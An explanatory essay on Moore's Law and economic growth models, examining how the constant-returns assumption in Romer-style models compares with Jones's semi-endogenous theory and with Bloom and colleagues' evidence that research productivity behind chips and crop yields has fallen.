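# Moore's Law and the assumption of exponential returns in economic models of technological progress

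## Moore's Law and the idea of a return on research

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip computes by turning many of them on and off, so the count gives a rough idea of what the chip can do. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, first described the pattern in 1965. It has since become the standard example of exponential technological progress.

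Moore's Law describes progress as a function of time alone, leaving out the research that engineers had to do for every doubling. Many economic models of growth do include research, and they often assume that a fixed amount of it yields a fixed percentage improvement each year, however far the technology has already come. This constant-returns assumption produces the same kind of curve as Moore's Law, but the curve is not evidence for the assumption because it does not show how much research was needed to sustain the doublings.

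### What Moore observed

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, for a ten-year forecast of the industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) based the forecast on cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. At any date, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore forecast this number, rather than the size of the largest chip anyone could build, and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

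Ten years later the annual doubling had more or less held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. It had supplied between six and seven of the sixteen doublings, and without it the pace had to drop. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

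The slower pace arrived sooner than Moore had predicted. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that he had delayed the change of slope in his forecast because Intel had a dense new type of memory chip on the way. Stray radiation turned out to corrupt the data in those chips, so Intel dropped them, and the slope changed at once. The two-year law therefore began as a judgement that one source of improvement was running out, which is a claim about returns on research.

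### Count, speed and cost

The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore crediting the eighteen-month version of his law to Dave House, an Intel colleague. House reasoned that because transistors were getting faster as well as more numerous, computer performance would double sooner than the transistor count. The confusion dates back to at least 1996, when Schaller's *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* wrongly attributed the eighteen-month figure to Moore's 1975 speech, in which Moore gave the figure as two years.

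Mollick (2006), a historian of Moore's Law, goes further and describes it as a series of different laws that replaced one another. Moore's early charts left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, because none came close to the complexity that manufacturing allowed, and later popular accounts reprinted the chart as if it covered chips in general. Memory chips then became the usual measure, and later processor speed. On this reading, the law stayed accurate partly because people kept revising it. Mollick does find that the density of memory chips doubled regularly, about every 26 months, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

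For decades, the differences between versions of Moore's Law hardly mattered, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper. Speed was the first to stop keeping pace with transistor counts. As transistors shrank, engineers had been able to raise a chip's clock frequency without using more power, a relation known as Dennard scaling. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates its breakdown to around 2006. Clock frequencies stalled near 4 GHz while transistor counts kept rising.

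Costs have stopped falling for at least some chips. The price per byte of ordinary computer memory has been flat for more than a decade, according to *The Future of Memory* (2025). For the most advanced processors, Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make in one recent generation of the manufacturer TSMC's process and will cost roughly $11 in a later one. These figures come from an analyst's model built on incomplete data, and Creative Strategies is more confident in the upward trend than in the dollar amounts.

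Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the number was doubling about every two and a half years (Fortune, 2015), and *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) treats Moore's Law as a benchmark that no longer governs how transistors shrink. From here on, "Moore's Law" refers to the historical pace, in which the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years.

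### Doubling times and log charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage over equal periods. Two conventions for stating that percentage often cause confusion because they give different figures for the same growth. Something that doubles every two years is 41% larger after one year, because 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. Economists more often quote the continuous rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant. This rate is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time, or about 35% a year in this example.

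| Doubling time | Continuous rate per year | Increase after one year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 69% | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| 18 months | 46% | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 24 months | 35% | 41% | 32-fold |
| 30 months | 28% | 32% | 16-fold |

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over a decade. If transistor counts double every two years, the popular eighteen-month version of Moore's Law overstates their number after ten years by a factor of three.

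On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, with the last doubling filling the top half. A log chart spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 2 million. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Moore drew his 1965 forecast on a log chart and later admitted that the scale made it hard for readers to notice that the line ran from sixty components to sixty thousand.

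### Growth as research productivity times research effort

To study how research affects technology, economists need a measure of each and a way to relate the two. For a chip, they can measure technology by the transistor count. For a whole economy, they usually use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If output rises by 3%, and extra workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that rise, TFP has grown by about 1%.

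Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A company that spends $50 million when such a worker earns $50,000 has an effort of 1,000 researchers. If wages and spending both double, its effort is still 1,000. The division also gives some weight to talent, since a company that has to hire weaker researchers will tend to pay them less. Research productivity is then the percentage improvement in the technology per unit of research effort, and it follows that

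growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort.

The equation is true by definition, because research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effort. It becomes a theory only when someone adds a claim about how research productivity behaves. One such claim, the constant-returns assumption, is that research productivity never changes, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth.

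The improvement is measured as a percentage, so going from a million transistors to two million counts as much as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't mean that researchers achieve less in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

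### Time, effort and production

The choice of horizontal axis for a chart of technological progress implies a theory of what progress depends on. Moore's Law uses calendar time. The constant-returns assumption suggests using cumulative research effort, measured for instance in researcher-years, each of which adds the same percentage improvement. A third approach uses cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Its best-known form is Wright's Law, under which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

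Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports semiconductor executive Wally Rhines's argument that this third relation is more fundamental. Cost per switch fell by a steady percentage from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits, and Rhines sees Moore's Law as the form this learning curve takes when production grows rapidly. According to Moore, the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled every year during part of the 1970s. Mollick agrees that the cost of memory chips fell quickly as output rose, but credits the efficiency of large-scale production rather than accumulated experience.

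The three axes are hard to tell apart while everything grows exponentially together. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every year, then cost falls by 20% a year and a logarithmic chart of cost against time is a straight line. If annual output then stops growing, each further doubling of the total takes twice as long as the last. The line against time bends, even though cost still falls by 20% with each doubling.

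### One line from two histories

The same difficulty arises with time and research effort. Consider two hypothetical chip firms that both double their transistor counts every two years for thirty years. One employs 100 researchers throughout. The other starts with 100 and doubles that number every decade, but each researcher contributes half as much to percentage growth as a researcher did ten years earlier. In the table, research productivity is the number of percentage points of annual growth per researcher.

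| Year | Transistors per chip, both firms (start = 1) | Fixed-staff firm: researchers | Fixed-staff firm: research productivity | Growing firm: researchers | Growing firm: research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.35 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 32 | 100 | 0.35 | 200 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 100 | 0.35 | 400 | 0.087 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 100 | 0.35 | 800 | 0.043 |

In every row, the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity is about 35% for both firms, and their log charts against time are identical. A reader cannot tell from the charts alone which firm has constant returns, even by measuring the slope more precisely.

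The two firms' progress looks different when plotted against cumulative research effort. The fixed-staff firm needs 1,000 researcher-years for every 32-fold advance. The growing firm, if it hires smoothly, needs about 1,400 for the first, 2,900 for the second and 5,800 for the third. Determining which firm the chip industry resembles requires counting its researchers, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind Moore's Law has risen 18-fold since 1971.

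### The law as a target

According to Moore, the chip industry at first gave no explicit thought to its pace, then noticed the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. A US technology roadmap, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates from 1992, set out when each new generation of manufacturing technology was due. It became an international roadmap in 1998 and ran until 2016. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, explains that Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time. Moore and close associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish the roadmaps.

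Competition kept chipmakers on schedule, because the first firm to sell a new generation of memory chips built up volume, cut its costs and undersold later entrants. Mollick's main case is the 64K memory chip of around 1980. American firms tried to leap ahead with more ambitious designs, while Japanese firms upgraded their existing ones, reached the market almost two years earlier and took it over. Being too ambitious could thus hurt a firm as much as being slow. Competition could also shorten the schedule. Moore recalled that once everyone understood that a new generation was due every three years, firms began aiming for two to get ahead of their rivals, and transistors shrank faster.

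If firms choose a growth rate first and then hire whatever staff they need to achieve it, the straight line doesn't show whether research is getting harder. Growth will look steady either way, and any increase in difficulty will show up in the research budget. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature when the weather gets colder, but the heating uses more fuel.

The history does not support treating Moore's Law as a mere convention. A target can keep progress on a trend only as long as physics allows it and somebody is willing to pay for it. Clock speeds stalled even though every chip maker wanted them to rise. In his 1975 speech, Moore also expected wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to keep growing at their past rate. A colleague worked out that this would mean a 57-inch wafer by 2000, but the industry was using 12-inch wafers when Moore told the story.

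### When research effort changes

As long as research effort keeps growing at its old rate, a forecaster can extend the trend line equally well for both imaginary firms. This method can fail when effort departs from its trend. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) describes one such case, in which economic growth slows because research productivity is falling and research inputs are growing more slowly.

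Suppose the growing firm's research productivity halves with every 32-fold advance in its technology, regardless of the date, and the firm stops hiring in year 30, when it has 800 researchers. Ten years later, the technology's growth rate has fallen from 35% to about 20%, and a doubling takes 3.4 years. The fixed-staff firm's technology still grows at 35%.

Now suppose instead that both firms double their staff overnight in year 30 and then keep it constant, ignoring any duplicated work. Both firms' growth rates jump to about 70%. The fixed-staff firm keeps growing at that rate, and after twenty years its chips have improved a millionfold. The growing firm's rate falls back to 35% after about seven years and continues to fall, so its chips improve less than a thousandfold over the same twenty years. This difference could not have been predicted from the firms' charts, which were identical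 for the first thirty years, and AI systems that do research could raise research effort much more abruptly than any chip maker's hiring ever did.

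## How growth models build in exponential progress

Most economists who model growth treat the whole economy like the fixed-staff chip firm. In 2017 Bloom and colleagues wrote that the overwhelming majority of growth papers from the previous decade assumed constant research productivity. This assumption enters through the equation for how technology improves, and a small change to that equation can make growth fade away or explode.

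### Technology from outside the model

Robert Solow's 1956 model explains output by labour, capital (machines and buildings) and the level of technology, A. Saving adds capital, but each extra machine per worker raises output by less than the one before, so an economy that only accumulates capital eventually stops growing. Lasting growth has to come from A, and Solow let A rise by a fixed percentage g every year:

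dA/dt = g × A.

In Solow's model, the level of technology, A, rises each year by an amount proportional to its current level, so it grows exponentially. Technology depends only on time, as transistor counts do in Moore's Law. Nothing people do in the model causes this growth, so a country could halve its research spending without affecting growth.

### A fixed staff and steady growth

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) treats technology as the result of research that firms pay for because they expect a profit. The model starts from the fact that any number of factories can use the same design at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte hard drive and builds a factory that produces 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory doubles the output without any further design work.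 If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 trillion megabytes a year, so doubling every input would triple the output.

In Romer's model A is the number of designs, and research adds to it according to the equation

dA/dt = delta × S × A,

where S is research effort and delta is a constant. Dividing both sides by A shows that technology grows at the rate delta × S. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, they will go on doing so forever, and 2,000 researchers would produce 4%.

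The A on the right-hand side means that researchers become more productive as knowledge accumulates. Romer argues that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer has far more designs to learn from. That is plausible, but the equation requires productivity to rise in exact proportion to A. Once there are ten times as many designs, each researcher has to produce ten times as many new ones a year.

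Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. If researchers' productivity rose more slowly than the stock of knowledge, A, skilled people would drift out of research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Whether this would happen was, in Romer's view, an empirical question that his kind of theory could not resolve. He also thought that assumptions about the far future hardly mattered for his purpose of learning how other variables affect the growth rate.

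Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in 1992 in which new products make old ones obsolete. They shared half of the 2025 economics prize for it, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). In their model, a constant number of researchers produces a constant flow of innovations, each of which raises productivity by a fixed percentage. As in Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, but growth continues because discoveries become larger in absolute terms rather than more numerous.

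The assumption is harder to spot in what economists call lab-equipment models. In these, a given amount of research spending, measured in goods, adds the same absolute amount to A at any level of technology. But output rises with A, so a country that devotes 3% of its output to research increases its spending in proportion to A. Wages rise with A too. Bloom and colleagues divide the spending by the wage to express it as a number of researchers, and show that a constant number again yields constant exponential growth.

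In all these models, a policy that permanently raises the number of researchers also permanently raises the growth rate. If a subsidy permanently increases the number of researchers by 10%, for example, growth rises from 2% to 2.2% a year. After a century, technology is 22% more advanced than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. Bloom and colleagues treat this permanent effect on growth as equivalent to constant research productivity, and they see it as the reason that assumption is so popular.

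### The problem of scale

If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, a growing population should make growth accelerate. If the population grows 1% a year and the share of people in research stays the same, the number of researchers doubles every 70 years. Growth of 2% would become 4% after 70 years and 8% after 140.

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) tests growth models against the observation that US growth rates show no large lasting changes. Whatever drives growth in a model must therefore have shown no such changes either, unless several of them happened to cancel out. Jones concluded that the research-based models fail this test, as do many models in which growth comes from accumulating capital. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) reports that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while productivity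 growth stayed roughly constant.

### The general idea production function

In response, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's equation. In a form that also allows for duplicated research, the modified version is

dA/dt = delta × S^lambda × A^(1 − beta).

Economists call this kind of equation an idea production function. As before, A is the level of technology, S is research effort and delta is a constant that depends on the units.

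Lambda, the duplication parameter, determines how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles annual progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them yields only 1.41 times as much progress, because some of them repeat one another's work. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark, partly because their measure of research effort already adjusts for talent. They expect more duplication from a sudden doubling of research than from a gradual one, and note that economists have not agreed on a value for lambda.

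Beta, the difficulty parameter, governs how the level of technology affects further progress. Dividing the equation by A gives

growth rate of A = delta × S^lambda / A^beta.

When technology doubles, the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve therefore falls by a factor of 2^beta. It halves if beta is 1 and falls to a quarter if beta is 2. If beta is 0, the level of technology doesn't affect the growth rate, and the constant-returns assumption holds. If lambda is also 1, the equation is Romer's.

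Two opposing forces determine beta. Past discoveries give researchers more to build on, but they also use up the easiest finds. If the two forces cancel out, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, and beta is 1. If depletion is stronger, beta is above 1. If beta is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not enough to keep percentage growth from falling. For beta to be 0, the help from past discoveries has to outweigh the depletion by exactly the right amount. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, finds "little in the way of intuition or evidence" for that case.

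The value of beta also depends on how one measures technology. If the number of transistors on a chip grows as the square of the chip's usefulness, beta for transistor counts is half of beta for usefulness. But if beta is 0 on one measure, it is also 0 on the other.

### Why zero is a knife-edge

If technology now grows 2% a year and research effort stays constant, the equation implies that the growth rate after t years is 2% divided by (1 + beta × 0.02 × t).

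| Beta | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | infinite | infinite |
| −0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 9.3 |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.67% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.4% | 2.2 |

With constant effort, technology grows exponentially only if beta is exactly 0, which is why economists call this a knife-edge case. If beta is negative, growth is hyperbolic, meaning it accelerates until the level of technology in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. If beta is positive, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

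A small departure from the knife-edge takes a very long time to have a visible effect on growth, so this objection is weaker than it may appear. With a beta of 0.1, growth takes 500 years to halve. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, accepts that models like Romer's can fit the data reasonably well if the true value is close to the knife-edge. The practical question is therefore whether beta is small enough to ignore over the forecast period.

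### Growth from growing research effort

If beta is positive, growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising. Jones's result about how fast it has to rise follows from the growth equation. For the growth rate to remain constant, S^lambda and A^beta must grow equally fast. The first grows at lambda times the growth rate of S, and the second at beta times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal and dividing by beta gives

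long-run growth of A = lambda × growth of S / beta.

Technology growth moves toward this rate whether it starts above or below it. When technology grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find more quickly than rising research effort can offset, and growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, rising effort more than offsets the added difficulty, and growth speeds up. The returns ratio, r, is lambda divided by beta. Along a path of steady growth, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings of technology.

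If lambda is 1 and beta is 2, then r is 0.5, and research effort that grows 4% a year produces technological growth of 2% a year. Over fifty years, effort rises 7.4-fold and technology 2.7-fold. If effort instead stays at its initial level, technological growth falls to 1% a year after 25 years and to about 0.7% after 50, by which time technology has improved only 1.7-fold.

In this model, unlike Romer's, a research subsidy raises growth only temporarily. If the subsidy permanently puts research effort 10% above the rising path it would otherwise have followed, growth jumps from 2% to 2.2% and then drifts back, losing half of the gain in about 17 years. Technology ends up, and remains, about 5% more advanced than it would have been. Romer was too quick to set aside what happens at very high levels of A, because that determines whether a subsidy can change growth permanently.

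The share of people who do research cannot rise without limit, so in the long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Jones's theory is called semi-endogenous because growth comes from deliberate research, as in Romer's model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth and other things that economists usually take as given. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the 1960s, and Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". Phelps came to believe it, and wrote that he would not want to rerun history with half the population for fear of losing Mozart.

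In this theory, technology eventually stagnates if the population keeps shrinking. If research effort falls by 1% a year from now on, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth of today's effort. If beta is 2, technology can then never become more than about 2.2 times as advanced as it is now. With constant returns it would still stagnate, at no more than 7.4 times today's level. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones summarises a 2022 article that reaches the same conclusion about living standards, and he mentions elsewhere that AI might one day replace people as researchers.

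Growth can be steady for a long time without matching its long-run rate. Jones attributes about 80% of US growth after the Second World War to rising education and a rising share of workers in research, neither of which can continue indefinitely. Only about 20% came from population growth in the countries that produce new ideas. On this account, US growth looked stable for decades because the temporary increases continued at a fairly even pace.

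### Spreading research over more products

In the late 1990s several economists found a way to reconcile constant returns with the rise in research effort. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt each published a version, as did Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson together. They argued that a larger economy makes more products, so its researchers are spread over more of them. An economy with 1,000 researchers and 10 products has 100 researchers per product. If it grows to 10,000 researchers and 100 products, it still has 100 per product, so each product improves at the same rate as before.

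This version keeps what many economists liked about Romer's model. A subsidy that puts more researchers on each product raises growth permanently, and growth can continue without a rising population.

Jones objected that the argument works only if the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population. If the number of products rises as population to the power 0.9, each doubling of the population leaves 7% more researchers on each product, and growth accelerates again. If the power is 1.1, each doubling leaves 7% fewer, and improvement within each product eventually dies out. Growth then comes only from the increasing variety of products, and is proportional to population growth. The argument also still requires beta to be 0 for each individual product.

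The requirement about the number of products seems the less troubling of the two. A drift of 7% per doubling of the population would be hard to notice within a century, and Bloom and colleagues report that Peretto cites a large literature in which variety and population rise together. The case then depends on beta for individual products. Economists can't test this with national totals, which don't show how many researchers work on each product, so they have to count the researchers behind a single product, such as a computer chip.

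However, economists can use national totals to test a different defence of constant returns. On this view, research productivity may fall within every product, but overall growth continues because people keep inventing new ones, as when electric power followed steam. Romer's original model can describe an economy in which all growth comes from new products. A constant total number of researchers should then be enough to sustain growth, even if research productivity falls within each product.

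### Every exponential needs a proportional equation

Jones points out that any model with lasting exponential growth must contain something whose yearly increase is proportional to its own size. This is technology in Solow's model, the stock of ideas in Romer's, people's skills in Robert Lucas's 1988 model, and the population in semi-endogenous models, including Jones's own.

Jones suggests testing each candidate by imagining that the quantity doubles while people's behaviour stays the same, and asking whether its yearly increase would also double. Capital does badly because its share of income is about a third, which suggests that doubling all machines would raise output by only about 26%. Skills would pass only if ten hours of study a week added twice as much to the abilities of someone already twice as skilled. Population does best, since twice as many people will have about twice as many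 children.

This is a good argument for a proportional equation, but it doesn't determine the growth rate. Birth rates in rich countries have already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant. If ideas get harder to find, the theory doesn't guarantee that exponential progress will continue.

### Searching among ideas

The models so far assume the form of the idea production function. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) derives one from a simple model of research as a search. In the model, each idea has a random quality that researchers learn only after finding it, and an idea is useful only if it is better than the best one found so far.

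Under these conditions, breakthroughs get rarer at a predictable rate. The hundredth idea has a one in a hundred chance of being the best yet, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. On average, the first 10 ideas include about 3 breakthroughs, the first 100 about 5, and the first 1,000 between 7 and 8. However quality is distributed, the total number of ideas must grow exponentially to keep breakthroughs coming at a steady rate. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents on US inventions had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew.

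Steady exponential growth requires the average breakthrough to be a constant percentage improvement, and Kortum proved that this happens only if the quality of new ideas follows a Pareto distribution, meaning that the chance an idea exceeds quality x is proportional to x^(−beta). If beta is 2, a quarter of the ideas that beat the current best are at least twice as good, no matter how good the current best is.

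The exponent in the Pareto distribution is the same beta as in the idea production function. The best of K ideas has a quality of roughly K^(1/beta), so technology's growth rate is the growth rate of K divided by beta. This is Jones's formula with lambda equal to 1. Beta can therefore be understood as a measure of how rare very good ideas are.

Kortum kept the distribution fixed for simplicity, so discoveries in his model do not make later ideas better. He suggested that later models could let successful research improve the distribution, in which case the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise more slowly. When Kortum chose parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted more research spending than actually occurs. When he used outside estimates of how much research raises productivity, he could match the spending, but industrial research then explained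 only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

### Combining ideas

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) was uncomfortable with having to assume a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain Pareto distributions, such as those of city sizes and incomes, as a result of exponential growth, so it is awkward to need one to explain growth. Jones instead treats each new idea as a combination of existing ingredients. If a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, 10 ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, 20 allow about a million and 30 about a billion. Most of these may be useless, and George Akerlof is said to have asked how many are like chicken ice cream.

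Because ingredients can be combined into so many recipes, technology can grow exponentially even if very good recipes are rare. Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution, a standard thin-tailed distribution in which extremely good recipes are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution. The quality of the best of K recipes then grows only with the logarithm of K. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. The quality of the best recipe therefore grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, and if that number grows exponentially, so does technology.

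Jones showed that Romer's model fits the same framework. The faster the number of ideas grows, the rarer good ideas can be without ending exponential progress.

| How the total number of ideas grows | Distribution of quality needed for exponential progress |
|---|---|
| By a constant number each year (Romer) | Log-Pareto: extremely good ideas are very common |
| Exponentially (Kortum) | Pareto |
| As 2^N, with N growing exponentially (Jones) | Thin-tailed, such as the normal distribution |

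The first row shows how strong the constant-returns assumption is. In a log-Pareto distribution, the chance of beating the current best idea depends on the logarithm of its quality. In the version that gives Romer's result, if one idea in ten exceeds a quality of about 22,000, one in twenty exceeds 485 million. Researchers would have to find improvements that large almost as easily as ordinary ones.

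Jones's model still requires growing research effort, since the number of ingredients grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. It also makes the strong assumption that researchers learn how good every recipe is, even though adding a thirty-first ingredient creates another billion of them.

Kortum's search model predicts a constant number of valuable new ideas per year, each a large improvement, while Jones's predicts an exponentially growing number of small improvements. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours his combination model. But Kortum found little trend in US patents from the 1920s to around 1990 after excluding those that originated abroad, and noted that including them would have produced a clear rise. Which model the evidence favours therefore depends on the period and on which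 patents one counts.

### What theory leaves to measurement

The models identify the conditions that exponential growth needs to last, but they don't show whether those conditions hold. Jones writes that only estimates of the parameters can show which class of model best describes long-run growth. Romer had earlier made a similar point about whether research opportunities were running out.

Even good data on steady growth would reveal only the returns ratio, lambda divided by beta, and a forecaster needs both values to predict what happens when research effort changes abruptly. If research effort grows 4% a year and technology 2%, the ratio is 0.5. Lambda could then be 1 and beta 2, or lambda could be 0.5 and beta 1, and both cases would produce the same steady growth. If research effort suddenly doubled, technology growth would jump to 4% in the first case but only to 2.8% in the second.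 If effort instead stopped growing, technology growth after fifty years would be 0.67% in the first case and 1% in the second.

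## Evidence from research spending

Computer chips are a good test of the constant-returns assumption because their progress is easy to measure and a fairly small group of companies did much of the research. Bloom and colleagues added up what these companies spent on research from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have become 18 times faster, so the assumption fails for the technology behind Moore's Law. Returns on chip research were still very high, with each doubling of effort yielding about five doublings of the transistor count.

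### Counting the researchers behind Moore's Law

The estimate starts with the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. It includes firms that are less well known today, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate early research effort and exaggerate its growth. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

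Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also do a lot of research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used the share of each company's patents in the semiconductor class to estimate how much of its research budget to count. They then divided spending by the skilled wage, measured as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing by national output per person instead gives similar results.

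Bloom and colleagues assumed that the transistor count grew 35% a year throughout. Any slowdown towards the end of the period would make the decline in research productivity steeper. With steady growth and an 18-fold rise in research effort, productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the research effort of 2014 would have doubled the transistor count about every 40 days.

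The size of the rise in research effort depends on which research is counted. The lowest estimate, 8-fold, counts each company's research budget in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, even for specialist chip firms. This excludes most of Intel's later spending, since semiconductors made up 75% of its patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Counting only Intel, or only Intel and its rival AMD, gives the highest estimate, about 350-fold. Intel was three years old in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company. The estimates that cover the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, so even the lowest is far from constant effort.

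### High but diminishing returns

In the idea production function, research productivity falls at the technology's growth rate multiplied by the difficulty parameter, beta. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while the technology grew 35% a year, so beta is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. If the duplication parameter, lambda, is 1, the returns ratio r is 1 divided by 0.2, or about 5.

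A beta of 0.2 means that each doubling of the transistor count raised the research effort needed for the next two-year doubling by about 15%. A chip company planning one or two generations ahead could almost ignore that increase. But the industry went through more than twenty doublings between 1971 and 2014, and these increases compounded, raising the effort needed roughly 18-fold.

One way to see what the extra researchers contributed is to ask what would have happened without them. Suppose the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level. Growth would have started at 35% and then declined as chips improved. With a beta of 0.2, the growth rate after t years is 35% divided by (1 + 0.07 × t), which gives 21% after ten years, 15% after twenty and just under 9% by 2014. The transistor count itself would have grown by a factor of

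(1 + 0.07 × 43)^5 ≈ 1,000.

At the actual trend rate of 35% a year, transistor counts grew about 3.4 million-fold. If research effort had stayed constant, the industry would have reached in 2014 the transistor counts it actually reached around 1991.

This calculation counts against the constant-returns assumption, which predicts that the frozen industry would have kept up with the real one. However, a thousandfold improvement from a fixed staff is still a remarkable return. Over the 43 years, the real industry did about six times as much research in total as the frozen one, and its chips ended up with more than 3,000 times as many transistors.

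The next table repeats the calculation for the other ways of counting research. The last column is rounded to one significant figure.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Beta | Returns ratio r | Growth in transistor count with effort frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms' budgets apportioned by patents | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.2 | 3,000-fold |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 0.16 | 6.3 | 2,000-fold |
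| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.2 | 1,000-fold |
| Main estimate, with half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 0.22 | 4.6 | 800-fold |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 | 100-fold |

The frozen-effort figures also depend on lambda, which cannot be estimated from a record of steady growth. Bloom and colleagues checked their results with a lambda of 0.75, which assumes that some simultaneous research is duplicated. Chip research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and beta is about 0.15. The returns ratio is still 5 because lambda and beta fall in the same proportion. But the frozen industry's gain rises to about 3,000-fold, since the researchers it never hired would have contributed less.

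The calculation is also uncertain because the equation attributes all of the increase in difficulty to the level of technology already reached. Chip designers benefited from advances in other fields, such as materials science. The frozen industry would have had these advances too, and if they depended on the date rather than on the state of chip technology, it might have done better than the calculation suggests. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help raises measured research productivity, so it could explain the decline only if there was more of it in the early years, and they know of no evidence that there was.

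### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

Chips could be an unusual case, so Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for other technologies. They found it falling almost everywhere, but at very different rates.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Annual change in research productivity | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
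| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed and crop-protection research | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
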